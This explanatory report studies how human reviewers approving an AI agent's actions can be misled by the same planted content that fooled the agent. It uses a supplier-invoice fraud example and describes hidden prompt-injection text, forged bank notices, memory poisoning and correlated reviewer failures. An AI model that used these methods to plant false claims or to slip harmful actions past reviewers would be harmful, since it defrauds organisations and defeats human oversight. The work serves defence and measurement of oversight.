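# When human reviewers inherit the manipulation aimed at the AI they oversee

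## What it means for a reviewer to inherit a manipulation

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out a task over many steps with little direction. It can read email and web pages, search company records, fill in forms and send messages. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, some of whom want the agent to do things its owner would not want. A common safeguard is to have a person review consequential steps before the agent takes them. This reviewer approves, rejects or corrects an AI's output, an action it proposes or an entry in its stored memory.

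A reviewer inherits a manipulation when the adversarial content that misled the model also leads them to accept a false claim or a harmful action, whether they saw that content themselves or only the model's output. This definition excludes bad reviews that the content did not influence, because they need different fixes. If an agent mistypes an account number on its own and the reviewer doesn't notice, the reviewer has missed an ordinary mistake. If a reviewer approves every request unread, they will approve an attacker's payment too, but the attacker's content did not persuade them.

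### The invoice example

A company might use an AI agent to handle supplier invoices. A supplier sends a genuine invoice for the amount in the contract. The agent checks the payment details on the supplier's website, where an attacker has posted a false notice that the supplier has moved to a new bank account. The agent drafts a change to the supplier's payment details and stores the new account number in the notes it keeps between sessions. Then it asks someone in the accounts department to approve the change, explaining that the supplier has changed banks and that the new details match the supplier's website.

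Fraudsters already manipulate human approvers without an AI agent. Hardy (2026), in *Your attacker has an AI assistant too*, describes a company that approves a wire transfer to an overseas supplier. The invoice is genuine, but the company uses a different account number because of an email from the managing director's own address, in his own phrasing, and nobody phones to check. The security-training firm SecureFlag teaches a similar case in which an attacker plants a doctored invoice, an AI finance assistant recommends urgent payment and explains why, and the manager approves without verifying the bank details. Agents also remove some older obstacles to this kind of fraud. As PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) points out, an agent with access to email, procurement and payment systems can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity.

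The attacker can plant an instruction or a false statement. In *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. On the supplier's page, this could be an instruction in white text on a white background to update the bank details and describe them as verified. The bank notice in the example contains only a false statement, so it is what *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) calls an attack by content.

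The stored account number creates a separate problem. *Memory poisoning* means getting a false or harmful entry into the notes an AI agent keeps between sessions. Here the entry is the attacker's account number, filed under the supplier's name. When next month's invoice arrives, the agent may find that number in its notes and see no change to report, so the reviewer might get no request at all. According to Princeton University's AI blog, a single implanted lie can shape every decision an agent makes afterwards. The reviewer in the accounts department is therefore deciding whether to approve both the payment and the stored account number, but the approval request may draw attention only to the payment.

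### Three routes to the wrong approval

On the direct route, the reviewer opens the supplier's page, reads the forged notice and believes it, just as the agent did. The agent has little influence on this mistake. It is an understandable one, because the notice appears at the right web address, under the right logo, next to the supplier's real phone number and opening hours.

On the relayed route, the reviewer sees only a summary of the page, which leaves out whatever was odd about the original, such as clumsy wording, a bank in an unexpected country or an edit made the night before. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, call this agent-mediated deception. The attacker corrupts what the agent reads, what it remembers or the tools it uses, and the agent then passes the deception on to the person who trusts it. They argue that the victim's frame of mind differs from that in phishing,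 because someone who has delegated a job asks whether it is done, rather than whether it is safe, as they would with an unsolicited email.

That argument fits best when the reviewer is also the person who set the task. An accounts clerk who only checks the agent's payments is more detached from the task, and may keep more of the suspicion they would bring to a stranger's email. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents typically ask their own users for approval while they work, so the person who wants the job finished must also look for reasons to stop it.

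Two habits of mind make the relayed route easier for an attacker. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice without giving enough weight to contrary evidence. The reviewer notices that the new account is in a country where the supplier has no office, but approves the payment because the agent got the last two hundred invoices right. *Anchoring* is the pull of a first value or answer on later judgements. The approval form opens with the new account number already filled in, so the reviewer looks for something wrong with that number instead of asking which account the supplier uses. Security practitioners treat the general danger as current. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of the main security risks of AI agents, includes confident, polished explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions, and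 has a separate entry for memory poisoning.

The double-counted route catches a more careful reviewer, who mistakes one source for two. The reviewer decides not to take the agent's request on trust and opens the supplier's page to check it. The notice is there and the account number matches, so the reviewer approves the request. But the agent got the number from that same page, so the match doesn't independently confirm it.

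This error, treating two opinions as independent evidence when they share a source, is called *correlation neglect*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as mistaking agreement between sources for independent corroboration. Suppose the reviewer starts out undecided and thinks such a notice is four times as likely to appear if the supplier really has changed banks as if it has not. The page alone then gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If the reviewer treats the agent's conclusion as a second piece of evidence of the same strength, the odds become 16 to 1, or about 94%, even though the reviewer has learned nothing new. A reviewer who wants to be 90% sure before approving would hold the payment based on the page alone, but would approve it after counting the agent's conclusion as well. On the direct route, by contrast, the page is persuasive enough by itself.

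Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model this mistake in a person working with an AI in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. They treat the person's and the AI's evidence as collections of cues, and define the overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the person already holds. Each side sums up its cues as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the cues support. A person who neglects the overlap and fully trusts the AI adds the AI's log-odds to their own, which is the same as multiplying the odds as above. Someone who allows for the overlap counts the shared cues only once. If the bank notice was the agent's only evidence, the overlap is total once the reviewer has read it, so the agent's agreement should not change the reviewer's odds.

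In the model, a more capable AI can make the human and AI together less accurate. This can happen when the person trusts the AI fully and ignores the overlap between their cues, and more than half of the AI's cues duplicate the person's own. A more capable AI then gives the person more evidence to count twice.

This model assumes that errors in the cues are random, but a tampered page is deliberately misleading, so even a single count of 4 to 1 gives the notice too much weight. A reviewer who did the calculation correctly would still lean towards believing the change, but would keep some doubt, perhaps enough to call and check.

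Whether the reviewer inherits the manipulation depends partly on *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A reviewer who half believes that the supplier has changed banks looks for the notice, finds it and stops, without ringing the supplier or asking why last month's invoice gave the old account. Ringing the number in the signed contract would give the reviewer information the attacker did not write, but the number on the altered page may reach the attacker.

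Another problem with the double-counted route is that the records will show that the reviewer opened the source and compared the numbers, as most review procedures require.

### Why organisations rely on a person

Part of the reason is that developers can't fully test an agent beforehand. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, and that thorough testing of many-step behaviour costs more than most organisations can afford. Some wrong actions are expensive or impossible to undo. Something therefore has to judge the agent's actions while it is running, and a person is the obvious choice.

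Mitchell and colleagues trace the "human in the loop" to several older traditions. In aviation, the person is there to prevent accidents. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person authorises grave decisions. In machine learning, the person's reactions become training data for the next version of the system. An approval button in an accounts system can serve all these purposes at once. A wrong approval may therefore lose a payment and, if a developer trains on approvals, also enter the next model's training data as an example of good work.

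*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight the safeguard that every legal regime relies on. The EU's AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, a possible tendency to over-rely on the output. This requirement is modest, because knowing about automation bias gives an accounts clerk no more information about the supplier's bank.

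Deployed agents also depend heavily on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, of which 74% rely primarily on human evaluation and 68% run for at most ten steps before someone intervenes. Human evaluation may include judging the quality of finished work as well as approving actions. *VerificAgent* (2025), which proposes a way to check what agents store in memory, calls human review indispensable and argues that any system of this kind must plan for a human veto.

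Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that current governance rules make a named person or organisation responsible for an AI system's risks, and do not let anyone delegate that responsibility to the system. This is a good reason to have a person in charge, but a weaker reason to have one approve each payment. According to Ghanem, people must own the specification of what a system ought to do, answer for the system and be able to halt it, but they do not have to sign off individual actions. The case for an approval step on every change of bank details therefore has to rest on the expectation that the person will catch the agent's mistakes.

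### The assumption behind the last check

A second check helps to the extent that it fails on different cases from the first. Ghanem calls this independence the resource that layered defences use up. Suppose the agent gets one change of bank details in a hundred wrong, and the reviewer overlooks one error in ten. If the reviewer's lapses fall at random, about one wrong change in a thousand gets past both. If they fall on exactly the cases that fooled the agent, the rate is still one in a hundred, and the company has paid for a reviewer who catches none of the agent's errors.

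There are decent reasons to expect people and models to fail differently. Ghanem argues that they learn by different processes, from different material and towards different ends. One objection is that people share blind spots too, having read the same textbooks and picked up the same habits, but Ghanem replies that the reviewer only needs to be independent of the model being reviewed. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes a related case for AI as an adviser in safety-critical work. It argues that people mostly fail by omission, because they are tired or their attention is divided, while an advisory AI mostly fails by raising false alarms or giving wordy warnings. Failures this different will seldom coincide, and the pair does better than the person alone.

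In the invoice case, the roles are reversed, with the agent proposing and the person checking, and there is also an attacker. Mistakes caused by tiredness can affect whichever invoice is on the screen, but an attacker can choose the supplier, wording and timing, and has every reason to choose ones that will get past both the agent and the clerk. A reviewer with an excellent record on ordinary mistakes could still do badly on invoices designed this way.

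The way an organisation arranges the review can also reduce the reviewer's independence. Ghanem treats independence as a property of a particular pairing of person and model, and argues that the person loses it by reading the model's verdict before forming a view. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes supervision that turns from scrutiny into confirmation because the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to judge independently. A clerk who has to clear forty requests before lunch and has no access to the supplier's contract is in that position, however sceptical they are.

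*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises the same doubt where the stakes are much larger. It covers an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. One objection is that the case relies on human oversight without justification. AI systems may produce more than people can realistically review, and they are more likely than human employees to make the same error in many places at once. The paper lists manipulation by model outputs among the predictable ways oversight can fail, along with automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure.

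The doubt matters most for *scalable oversight*, methods meant to let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than they are. In the invoice case, an agent might have compared thousands of contracts and bank letters in a dozen languages. The clerk cannot redo that work and relies on a second AI to help decide whether the agent's conclusion is sound. If the second AI has read the same tampered page, its agreement is not independent confirmation.

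Whoever runs a human check therefore has to establish when the reviewer fails on different cases from the model, and how to tell. A year of approvals without complaints isn't enough evidence, because a payment that the agent and the reviewer both got wrong looks the same in the log as one they both got right, at least until the supplier reports that it hasn't been paid.

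## Which manipulations can reach the reviewer

Whether a reviewer fails on the same cases as the agent depends partly on what the attacker has planted. Some material would mislead only a model, some only a person, and some either of them reading alone. In the invoice example, the white-text instruction works only on the model, because a person sees an empty strip. Visible text can also work only on models if a person would find it absurd. Schlichtkrull calls false information written specifically for AI agents "botbait", and gives the example of fake marketplace listings in which the seller warns human shoppers not to buy. Other tricks work only on people. If the forged bank notice includes a phone number that the attacker answers, it can mislead a clerk who calls to check, but not an agent that can't make calls.

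This sorting applies to the source material, but reviewers often see only the agent's account of it. A clerk who would never obey the white text on the supplier's page may well believe the word "verified" if the agent repeats it in the approval request. The clerk can catch this fairly easily by opening the page, finding no visible notice about a new bank and holding the payment. Opening the page helps much less when the notice is visible and convincing enough to mislead both the agent and the clerk.

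### False information without instructions

Schlichtkrull mainly argues that attackers don't need hidden instructions, because an agent that acts on what it reads will also act on a lie. Suppose a website sells airline tickets for £100. In one version, the seller adds a command to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. In another, the seller falsely promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. A filter can look for the command, but the refund promise contains none, and it would be an excellent reason to buy if it were true.

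The wording doesn't show that a claim is false either. Schlichtkrull points out that true and false claims generally look alike, and that AI can imitate the style of truthful writing. An agent therefore has to look outside the document for evidence about the claim and whoever made it.

A human reviewer has the same problem, so attacks by content are the most likely to fool both the reviewer and the AI. The refund promise would appeal to any buyer, and an attacker can borrow from scams, propaganda and misleading advertising that already work on people. The attacker's real target may even be the person, reached through the agent. Schlichtkrull tested only models, however, so the claim that these attacks would also fool reviewers is an inference.

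The test covered 60 invented cases, ten in each of six areas such as finance, healthcare and charity. Each of 19 models played a research agent that had found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for its user. On average, the models passed on 88.6% of the documents. The lowest rate was 61.7%, for Claude Sonnet 4, and three models reached 98.3%. The models passed on almost every fake charity appeal, compared with 71.4% of the financial cases. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. Including a false claim in a summary is a milder failure than sending money because of it, but the summary may be all that a reviewer reads.

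Schlichtkrull then gave the models either a sentence refuting the document or a critical note about its source. The share that GPT-4.1 passed on fell from 90% to 45% with the refutation, to 25% with the source note and to 6.7% with both. The source note worked better than the refutation for all 19 models. But Schlichtkrull wrote these aids knowing which documents were false, whereas automated fact-checking systems, according to the paper, get only 60–65% of real-world claims right. A source note would also do little for the invoice clerk, because the attacker has altered the genuine supplier's website, which has a good reputation.

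### Fake threat reports and professional readers

There is some direct evidence that planted text can mislead both professionals and machines. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues studied threat intelligence, the reports on hackers and software flaws that security teams share. They further trained GPT-2, a language model that is tiny by current standards, on security news, vulnerability records and technical reports about hacking groups. They then gave it the first sentence of a genuine report and had it write the rest. One fake opened with a true sentence about the espionage group APT41, then placed the group in Russia when it is actually Chinese.

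Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each labelled 28 genuine and 28 fake samples as true or false. They accepted 220 of the 280 fakes, a miss rate of about 79%, and rejected 74 of the 280 genuine samples, a false rejection rate of about 26%. They therefore called fake samples true slightly more often than genuine ones (79% against 74%). The paper gives their overall accuracy as 36.8%, but its counts add up to 266 correct labels out of 560, or 47.5%, which is close to guessing.

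Ranade and colleagues also fed fake text into an automated system that extracts facts from threat reports and stores them in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. After processing a fake report on the SolarWinds hack, the system recorded "clicks an icon" as a method used in that attack, and later searches returned it alongside the true entries. The same kind of text therefore misled both the professionals and the software. But nobody asked the professionals to check the software's output, so the study shows that they share a weakness with the software without showing that reviewers inherit manipulation aimed at it.

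The 560 labels came from only ten people, so one gullible or suspicious participant could shift the totals noticeably. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) treat the result as pivotal in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, their survey of 74 studies, but they also list it among human evaluations with too few participants.

The participants also had to work without search engines, so the test measures how well experts can judge a report by reading it. An analyst at work could quickly look up APT41. *AuthRank* (2025) describes an automated version of that outside check, which scores each source's credibility before a language model answers. Each of its five test cases mixed ten poisoned passages with ordinary sources. In one, the passages linked the hacking group CozyBear to China, but the model relied on Wikipedia and answered correctly. It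 was not misled in most of the other cases either, but five cases are too few to establish how well the method works.

### Images that mislead networks and people

Researchers had already used pictures to test whether a manipulation tuned against a machine would also work on people. An adversarial image is an image altered, usually slightly, to make a neural network misclassify it. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the network's answer and adjusts the pixels accordingly. Nobody can do that calculation for a human brain, but alterations that fool several networks often fool another network the attacker has never examined, so they might fool people too.

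In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tuned images to fool ten networks at once, after adding a filter that blurs a picture roughly as the eye does. The attacks succeeded 57–89% of the time against two other networks. The researchers showed the images to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

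People made more mistakes on these images than on the originals or on a control version, in which the researchers added the same alteration upside down. The extra errors therefore didn't come just from a noisier picture. When neither answer was correct, people tended to choose the one the attack favoured. With unlimited time, they generally still saw the original category.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. With brief viewing, the attack raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. The standardised effect size was 0.66, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. They also showed people two versions of the same picture with no time limit and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The smallest alteration changed no pixel by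 more than 2 steps on a 255-step scale. With that alteration, people in one experiment chose the version the attack favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 85.3% for a neural network.

Other work leaves it unclear how similarly people and networks interpret adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict the label a network will give such an image, but this does not show that they would make the same mistake themselves. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, agreement between people and networks fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answers.

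The effect on people was small and mostly disappeared when they had enough time, which is useful to know when setting up a review. A lie in plain language doesn't have to carry over from the AI to people, because the attacker can write it for people directly.

### Sixteen deceptive web designs

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of the situation in this report, where a person watches an agent that meets a manipulation. Dark patterns are web designs that push users into choices they would not otherwise make. The researchers built 16 shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern, and first ran six AI agents through them.

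They then recruited 22 people. Each did eight tasks alone and eight while watching recordings of Operator, the OpenAI web-browsing agent that had done best in the first phase. While watching, participants approved the agent's actions by letting the recording run and objected by skipping the task. The table shows the share of people who avoided each design and what Operator did unsupervised in the first phase.

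| Design | What it does | People alone | People watching | Operator unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding steps | Puts needless steps in the way | 100.0% | 100.0% | Avoided it |
| Bait and switch | Leads somewhere other than promised | 70.0% | 91.7% | Avoided it |
| Hiding information | Slips an extra item into the cart | 70.0% | 100.0% | Avoided it |
| Visual steering | Makes one option stand out | 90.9% | 100.0% | Avoided it |
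| Emotional manipulation | Uses words or pictures to stir feelings | 83.3% | 100.0% | Avoided it |
| Choice overload | Offers too many options to compare | 100.0% | 100.0% | Avoided it |
| Social proof | Misstates what other people do | 100.0% | 90.9% | Avoided it |
| Nagging | Interrupts repeatedly | 83.3% | 100.0% | Avoided it |
| Scarcity claims | Exaggerates shortage or popularity | 90.9% | 100.0% | Avoided it |
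| Urgency | Sets a false deadline | 100.0% | 100.0% | Avoided it |
| Shaming | Attaches guilt to refusing | 100.0% | 100.0% | Avoided it |
| Bad defaults | Ticks a consent box in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% | Asked the user |
| Trick questions | Words a choice confusingly | 45.5% | 81.8% | Asked the user |
| Forced disclosure | Presses for unnecessary information | 25.0% | 50.0% | Asked the user |
| Forced registration | Makes an optional account look compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% | Asked the user |
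| Hidden information | Disguises relevant details | 20.0% | 33.3% | Asked the user |

When people supervised the agent, they avoided the design more often in ten of Tang and colleagues' 16 tasks, less often in two and equally often in four, where avoidance was already at 100%. The paper's statement that people were less likely to fall for the design in 14 of the tasks is therefore too strong.

The percentages imply only ten to twelve people in each condition for each design. The fall for social proof amounts to one person, and the fall for forced registration, from 4 in 10 to 3 in 12, could easily be chance. The rise for bad defaults, from 4 in 12 to 8 in 10, is less likely to be chance.

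The last column suggests that people and agents may not fail on different cases. The five designs that Operator could not handle without stopping to ask were also the hardest for people, who avoided them only 20–45.5% of the time when working alone, compared with at least 70% for each of the other eleven. The designs that caught only people were fairly weak. For instance, all six agents ignored the emotional manipulation, but so did 10 of the 12 people who met it alone.

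### Avoiding more while noticing less

After each task, Tang and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed a manipulative design. Participants said no 59% of the time when they worked alone and 66% of the time when they watched the agent. When supervising, people were better at avoiding the manipulative designs but slightly less aware of them.

One explanation is that people could avoid a design by ending the task, without knowing what was wrong. Watchers often did this when the agent behaved unexpectedly, for example when it accepted terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Another is that the agent sometimes avoided the manipulation for them. Several watchers looked only at the product the agent had picked and never saw the pressure to buy the others.

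Ending tasks early can be a sensible policy, but it makes avoidance of dark patterns a poor measure of judgement. Every site in the study contained a dark pattern, so the study could not measure false rejections. A reviewer who objected to almost everything could have scored very well, but would hold up most of the genuine invoices in an accounts department.

The study also can't isolate inherited manipulation. Tang and colleagues don't state in their main text whether Operator had fallen for the design in each recording. For bad defaults, 8 of the 10 watchers avoided the manipulation, but that 80% rate doesn't show whether they were correcting Operator. If Operator had left the consent box ticked, eight people caught its error and two repeated it. If it had unticked the box, the watchers could succeed by doing nothing, and the two failures were not inherited from the agent.

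To separate these cases, the researchers would have to split the results by whether the agent fell for the design. They could then compare people who watched a misled agent with people who faced the same design alone. If the watchers failed more often, that would be evidence that the agent's behaviour had added to the manipulation on the page.

### Different reasons for the same mistake

People and agents can fail on the same web page for different reasons. In Tang and colleagues' first phase, the pre-ticked consent box appeared in the reasoning of both Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3, but both left it ticked because the task didn't require them to change it. Claude 3.7 also detected a duplicate item in the shopping cart but still went to the checkout. Most people who noticed the extra item removed it because they remembered wanting only one.

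People had their own weaknesses. Five participants scanned pages for whatever stood out, so they missed details buried in the text. Others accepted compulsory registration because so many websites ask for it. Tang and colleagues conclude that people fail through habit and mental shortcuts, while agents fail because they prioritize finishing the task. They also caution that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its choice.

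These differences give a reviewer some chance of catching what the agent lets through, particularly when the result visibly differs from what the person wanted. They help less with buried terms, because a hurried person skips them and an agent accepts them to finish the task.

Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas (2025), in *Persuasion at Play*, compared human and model judgements of the same online rumours. On a correlation scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship, the three models scored 0.41, 0.12 and 0.03 against people, so their judgements overlapped only partly. The study had only a few participants and used older models. The people had also read model-written arguments, while the models had read human-written ones, which could account for some of the disagreement.

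People and models also differ as attackers. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, asked both to rewrite statements to mislead a program trained to detect lies. Each attacker had up to ten tries per statement and saw the program's verdict after each one. The language model, Llama 3.3, got 90.6% of the lies it worked on to pass as truth, compared with 52.7% for people. It got only 4.2% of the true statements to pass as lies, compared with 52.2% for people.

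In the relayed route, the reviewer reads only the agent's summary, which is a paraphrase and could remove signs of a lie without anyone intending it. When the researchers asked Llama to paraphrase each statement once, with no mention of deception, 35.4% of the lies still passed as truth, compared with 53.8% on Llama's first try at deceiving the program. The judge was a program, so the experiment doesn't establish how much paraphrasing would reduce a human reviewer's ability to detect lies. However, Pfründer and colleagues cite earlier research in which the average person detected lies barely better than chance.

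### Sorting the attacks on the invoice

An organisation can sort attacks by testing the agent and the reviewer separately before it tests them together. For the invoice agent, the steps could be as follows.

1. List everything the agent reads that an outsider can write or alter. This includes the invoice, the supplier's emails, the supplier's website and the agent's stored notes, which an attacker may already have poisoned.
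2. Plant a test attack in a copy of one of these sources and run the agent without a reviewer. Record whether it proposes the wrong account.
3. Show the same source to clerks who haven't seen the agent's answer, at their normal working pace. Record whether they would approve the new account, and do the same with an honest change of bank to see how often they reject a correct one.
4. Show other clerks only the approval request that the agent wrote after the attack.
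5. For any attack that succeeds in both step 2 and step 3, look for evidence that the attacker could not have written.

The white-text instruction will probably mislead the agent in step 2 and fail with the clerks in step 3, since they see no bank notice. If it misleads the clerks in step 4, it does so through the agent's request, and the company can respond by requiring them to find the new account number in the visible source. The attacker's phone line won't affect the agent but may deceive clerks in step 3 if they call the number on the page.

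The forged bank notice is likely to succeed in all three tests. Sending the clerk back to the supplier's website would only show them the same lie again, so the approval form should direct them to call the number in the signed contract.

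## Measuring whether reviewers repeat the model's errors

Testing the agent and the clerks separately shows which attacks can mislead each of them, but not how often a forged bank notice fools both when a clerk reviews the agent's request. To measure that, the company needs test cases with known answers, a record of which ones fooled the agent, and the clerk's decision on each of those.

### The miss rate on the agent's own errors

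Suppose the company prepares 1,000 invoices, each with a planted attack, and the agent proposes the attacker's account for 200 of them. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The company already knows that its reviewers miss 10% of ordinary errors, such as mistyped account numbers. At that rate, they would miss 20 of the agent's 200 errors. If they instead miss 60%, 120 get through.

The company therefore has to measure the miss rate on the cases that fooled the agent, because mixing in other errors can hide the problem. In a test with 900 ordinary errors and 100 that had fooled the agent, the same reviewers would miss 150 out of 1,000, and a 15% miss rate might look acceptable.

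Ghanem turns this comparison into a ratio, dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors that someone planted independently. Here the ratio is 60% to 10%, or 6. A ratio of 1 means the reviewer and the agent fail independently, and a ratio below 1 means the reviewer is especially good at catching the agent's errors. The planted errors must be about as hard to spot as the agent's, though. If typing mistakes are obvious and forged notices are not, the ratio will be above 1 even for reviewers who have never seen the agent's output.

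In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose a fuller procedure for hospitals. Clinicians record a diagnosis before they see the model's, and evaluators run a fixed version of the model on the same information. The evaluators score both diagnoses against an agreed answer and sort the cases into four groups: both right, only the model wrong, only the clinician wrong, and both wrong. This first round shows only how often the model was right when the clinician was wrong, and so how much it could help in principle. The evaluators therefore repeat the audit with clinicians who can see the model's output.

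Accuracy figures alone would not show this. Amoei and colleagues point out that if two models are both 90% accurate, one may go wrong on the cases that clinicians get wrong, while the other gets those cases right. They know of no hospital that has published the four-way breakdown for its own cases. Data on attacks may be scarcer still. In the open-source intelligence studies that Palmieri and colleagues surveyed, researchers had tested agentic systems only under benign conditions.

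### Shared difficulty without influence

A reviewer can repeat the agent's errors without being influenced by the agent, because some cases are hard for everyone. Software engineers worked out the mathematics of this in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program, assuming the programs would rarely fail together.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that this assumption holds only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose two teams never communicate, so that on any given input their programs fail independently. If one program fails on a randomly chosen input, that input is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

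An experiment by Knight and Leveson bore this out. They ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases and found far more joint failures than they would have if the programs had failed independently (described in Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001, *Modelling software design diversity*). Even so, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs.

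Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, which may find different inputs difficult. The same formula works for a person and a model. For each case, let *m* be the chance that the model gets it wrong and *h* the chance that a reviewer working separately gets it wrong. Then

P(both fail) = E[*m*] E[*h*] + Cov(*m*, *h*)

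E[*m*] and E[*h*] are the average failure rates of the model and the reviewer over all cases, and their product is the rate at which both would fail if their failures were independent. The covariance, Cov(*m*, *h*), is positive if the model and the reviewer tend to find the same cases hard.

To see how much difference this makes, suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard.

| Cases | Model wrong | Reviewer wrong | Both wrong |
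|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Hard half | 35% | 18% | 6.3% |
| All cases | 20% | 10% | 3.2% |

Within each half, the model and the reviewer fail independently, so the last column is the product of the two before it. Over all cases, they fail together 3.2% of the time, compared with 2% if their failures were independent overall. The 1.2-point difference is the covariance. Out of 1,000 cases, the model gets 200 wrong, and 175 of those are hard. The reviewer misses 16% of the 200 (32 cases), compared with 10% of all cases, even though the reviewer never sees the model's answer.

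The covariance can also be negative. If the reviewer failed on 18% of the model's easy cases and 2% of its hard ones, the reviewer and the model would both fail only 0.8% of the time. Littlewood and Miller showed that performing better than independence is possible in theory, but Littlewood and colleagues conclude that nobody can assume a particular level of dependence without measuring it.

The gap can be much larger when failures cluster on a few rare inputs, as they might with a clever attack. In an invented example by Littlewood and colleagues, a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two such programs would fail together on about 3 inputs in 100,000, but in the example they fail together on 370.

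Research on face recognition has measured whether people and algorithms find the same cases difficult. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of photographs of different people that four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. They showed the pairs to 801 untrained people without revealing the algorithms' decisions. People wrongly accepted 8.5% of the pairs that the algorithms accepted only at a looser security setting, and 21% of those that the algorithms accepted at a stricter one.

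A stricter setting removes the easier impostors, leaving pairs that look alike to people too. (The paper states that people's detection rates fell by more than half, but its figures show they fell from 91.5% to 79%.) The stricter setting is still safer overall, because it cuts the algorithm's false matches about a hundredfold while the reviewer's miss rate rises about two and a half times. But a company that upgrades its agent shouldn't assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of the new agent's errors as they did of the old one's.

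Edakoth and colleagues also found that people missed errors at nearly twice the rate with some algorithms as with others of similar accuracy. An organisation choosing between two equally accurate models could therefore pick the one whose errors its reviewers catch more often.

In some tasks, people's correct answers overlap only a little with models'. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, had 136 people and four AI models judge whether photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes were real or AI-generated. The correlation between people's and models' correct answers was 0.26 to 0.34 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between models. A person would therefore provide a more independent check on a model than a second model would.

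An independent reviewer can still be bad at the task. On images from one of the two strongest generators, the models detected 5.9% of the fakes on average, and people were right 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

### Separating the page from the agent's request

A high miss rate on the agent's errors could thus come from hard cases, a persuasive page or the agent's description of that page. To separate these causes, the company can run a test with four groups of reviewers, or arms. Everyone judges the same false claim, that a supplier has moved to a particular account. The company randomly assigns each reviewer to see either a clean or a tampered copy of the supplier's page, with or without the request that the misled agent wrote. The request has the same wording in both groups that see it, and nobody judges the same case twice.

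These are invented results for the share of reviewers who endorse the false claim:

| Supplier's page | Agent's request withheld | Agent's request shown |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10% | 35% |
| Tampered | 30% | 60% |

With a clean page and no request, 10% of reviewers endorse the claim, through carelessness or because it sounds plausible. Tampering with the page raises this to 30%, so the attacker's content adds 20 points by the direct route. Showing the agent's request with a clean page raises it to 35%, so the relayed route adds 25 points. Adding both effects to the 10% gives 55%, but 60% endorse the claim when they see the tampered page and the request together. The extra 5 points are the interaction between the two.

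All four groups judge the same cases, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gaps between them. If we instead compare the cases an AI got right with those it got wrong, difficulty could explain the gap. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. They warn that readers may seem to depend heavily on the software only because the set contains easy cases that both get right and hard cases that both get wrong.

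The interaction may come from correlation neglect, where reviewers treat the page and the request as two separate sources, a mistake researchers have also studied in radiologists. But 5 points is weak evidence for this, because the sign of the interaction depends on the scale. In odds, tampering with the page multiplies the baseline of 1 to 9 by about 3.9, and showing the request multiplies it by about 4.8. Together, these multipliers would lead 67.5% of reviewers to endorse the claim. The actual 60% is below that figure but above the 55% expected from adding percentage points. Percentage points are the better scale for estimating how many bad payments will get through, but we can't infer from them how reviewers combined the evidence.

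In practice, a clerk could see the misled agent's request beside a clean page if the attacker removes the bank notice after the agent has read it. The same design also works for an agent's stored notes, with a poisoned memory in place of the tampered page.

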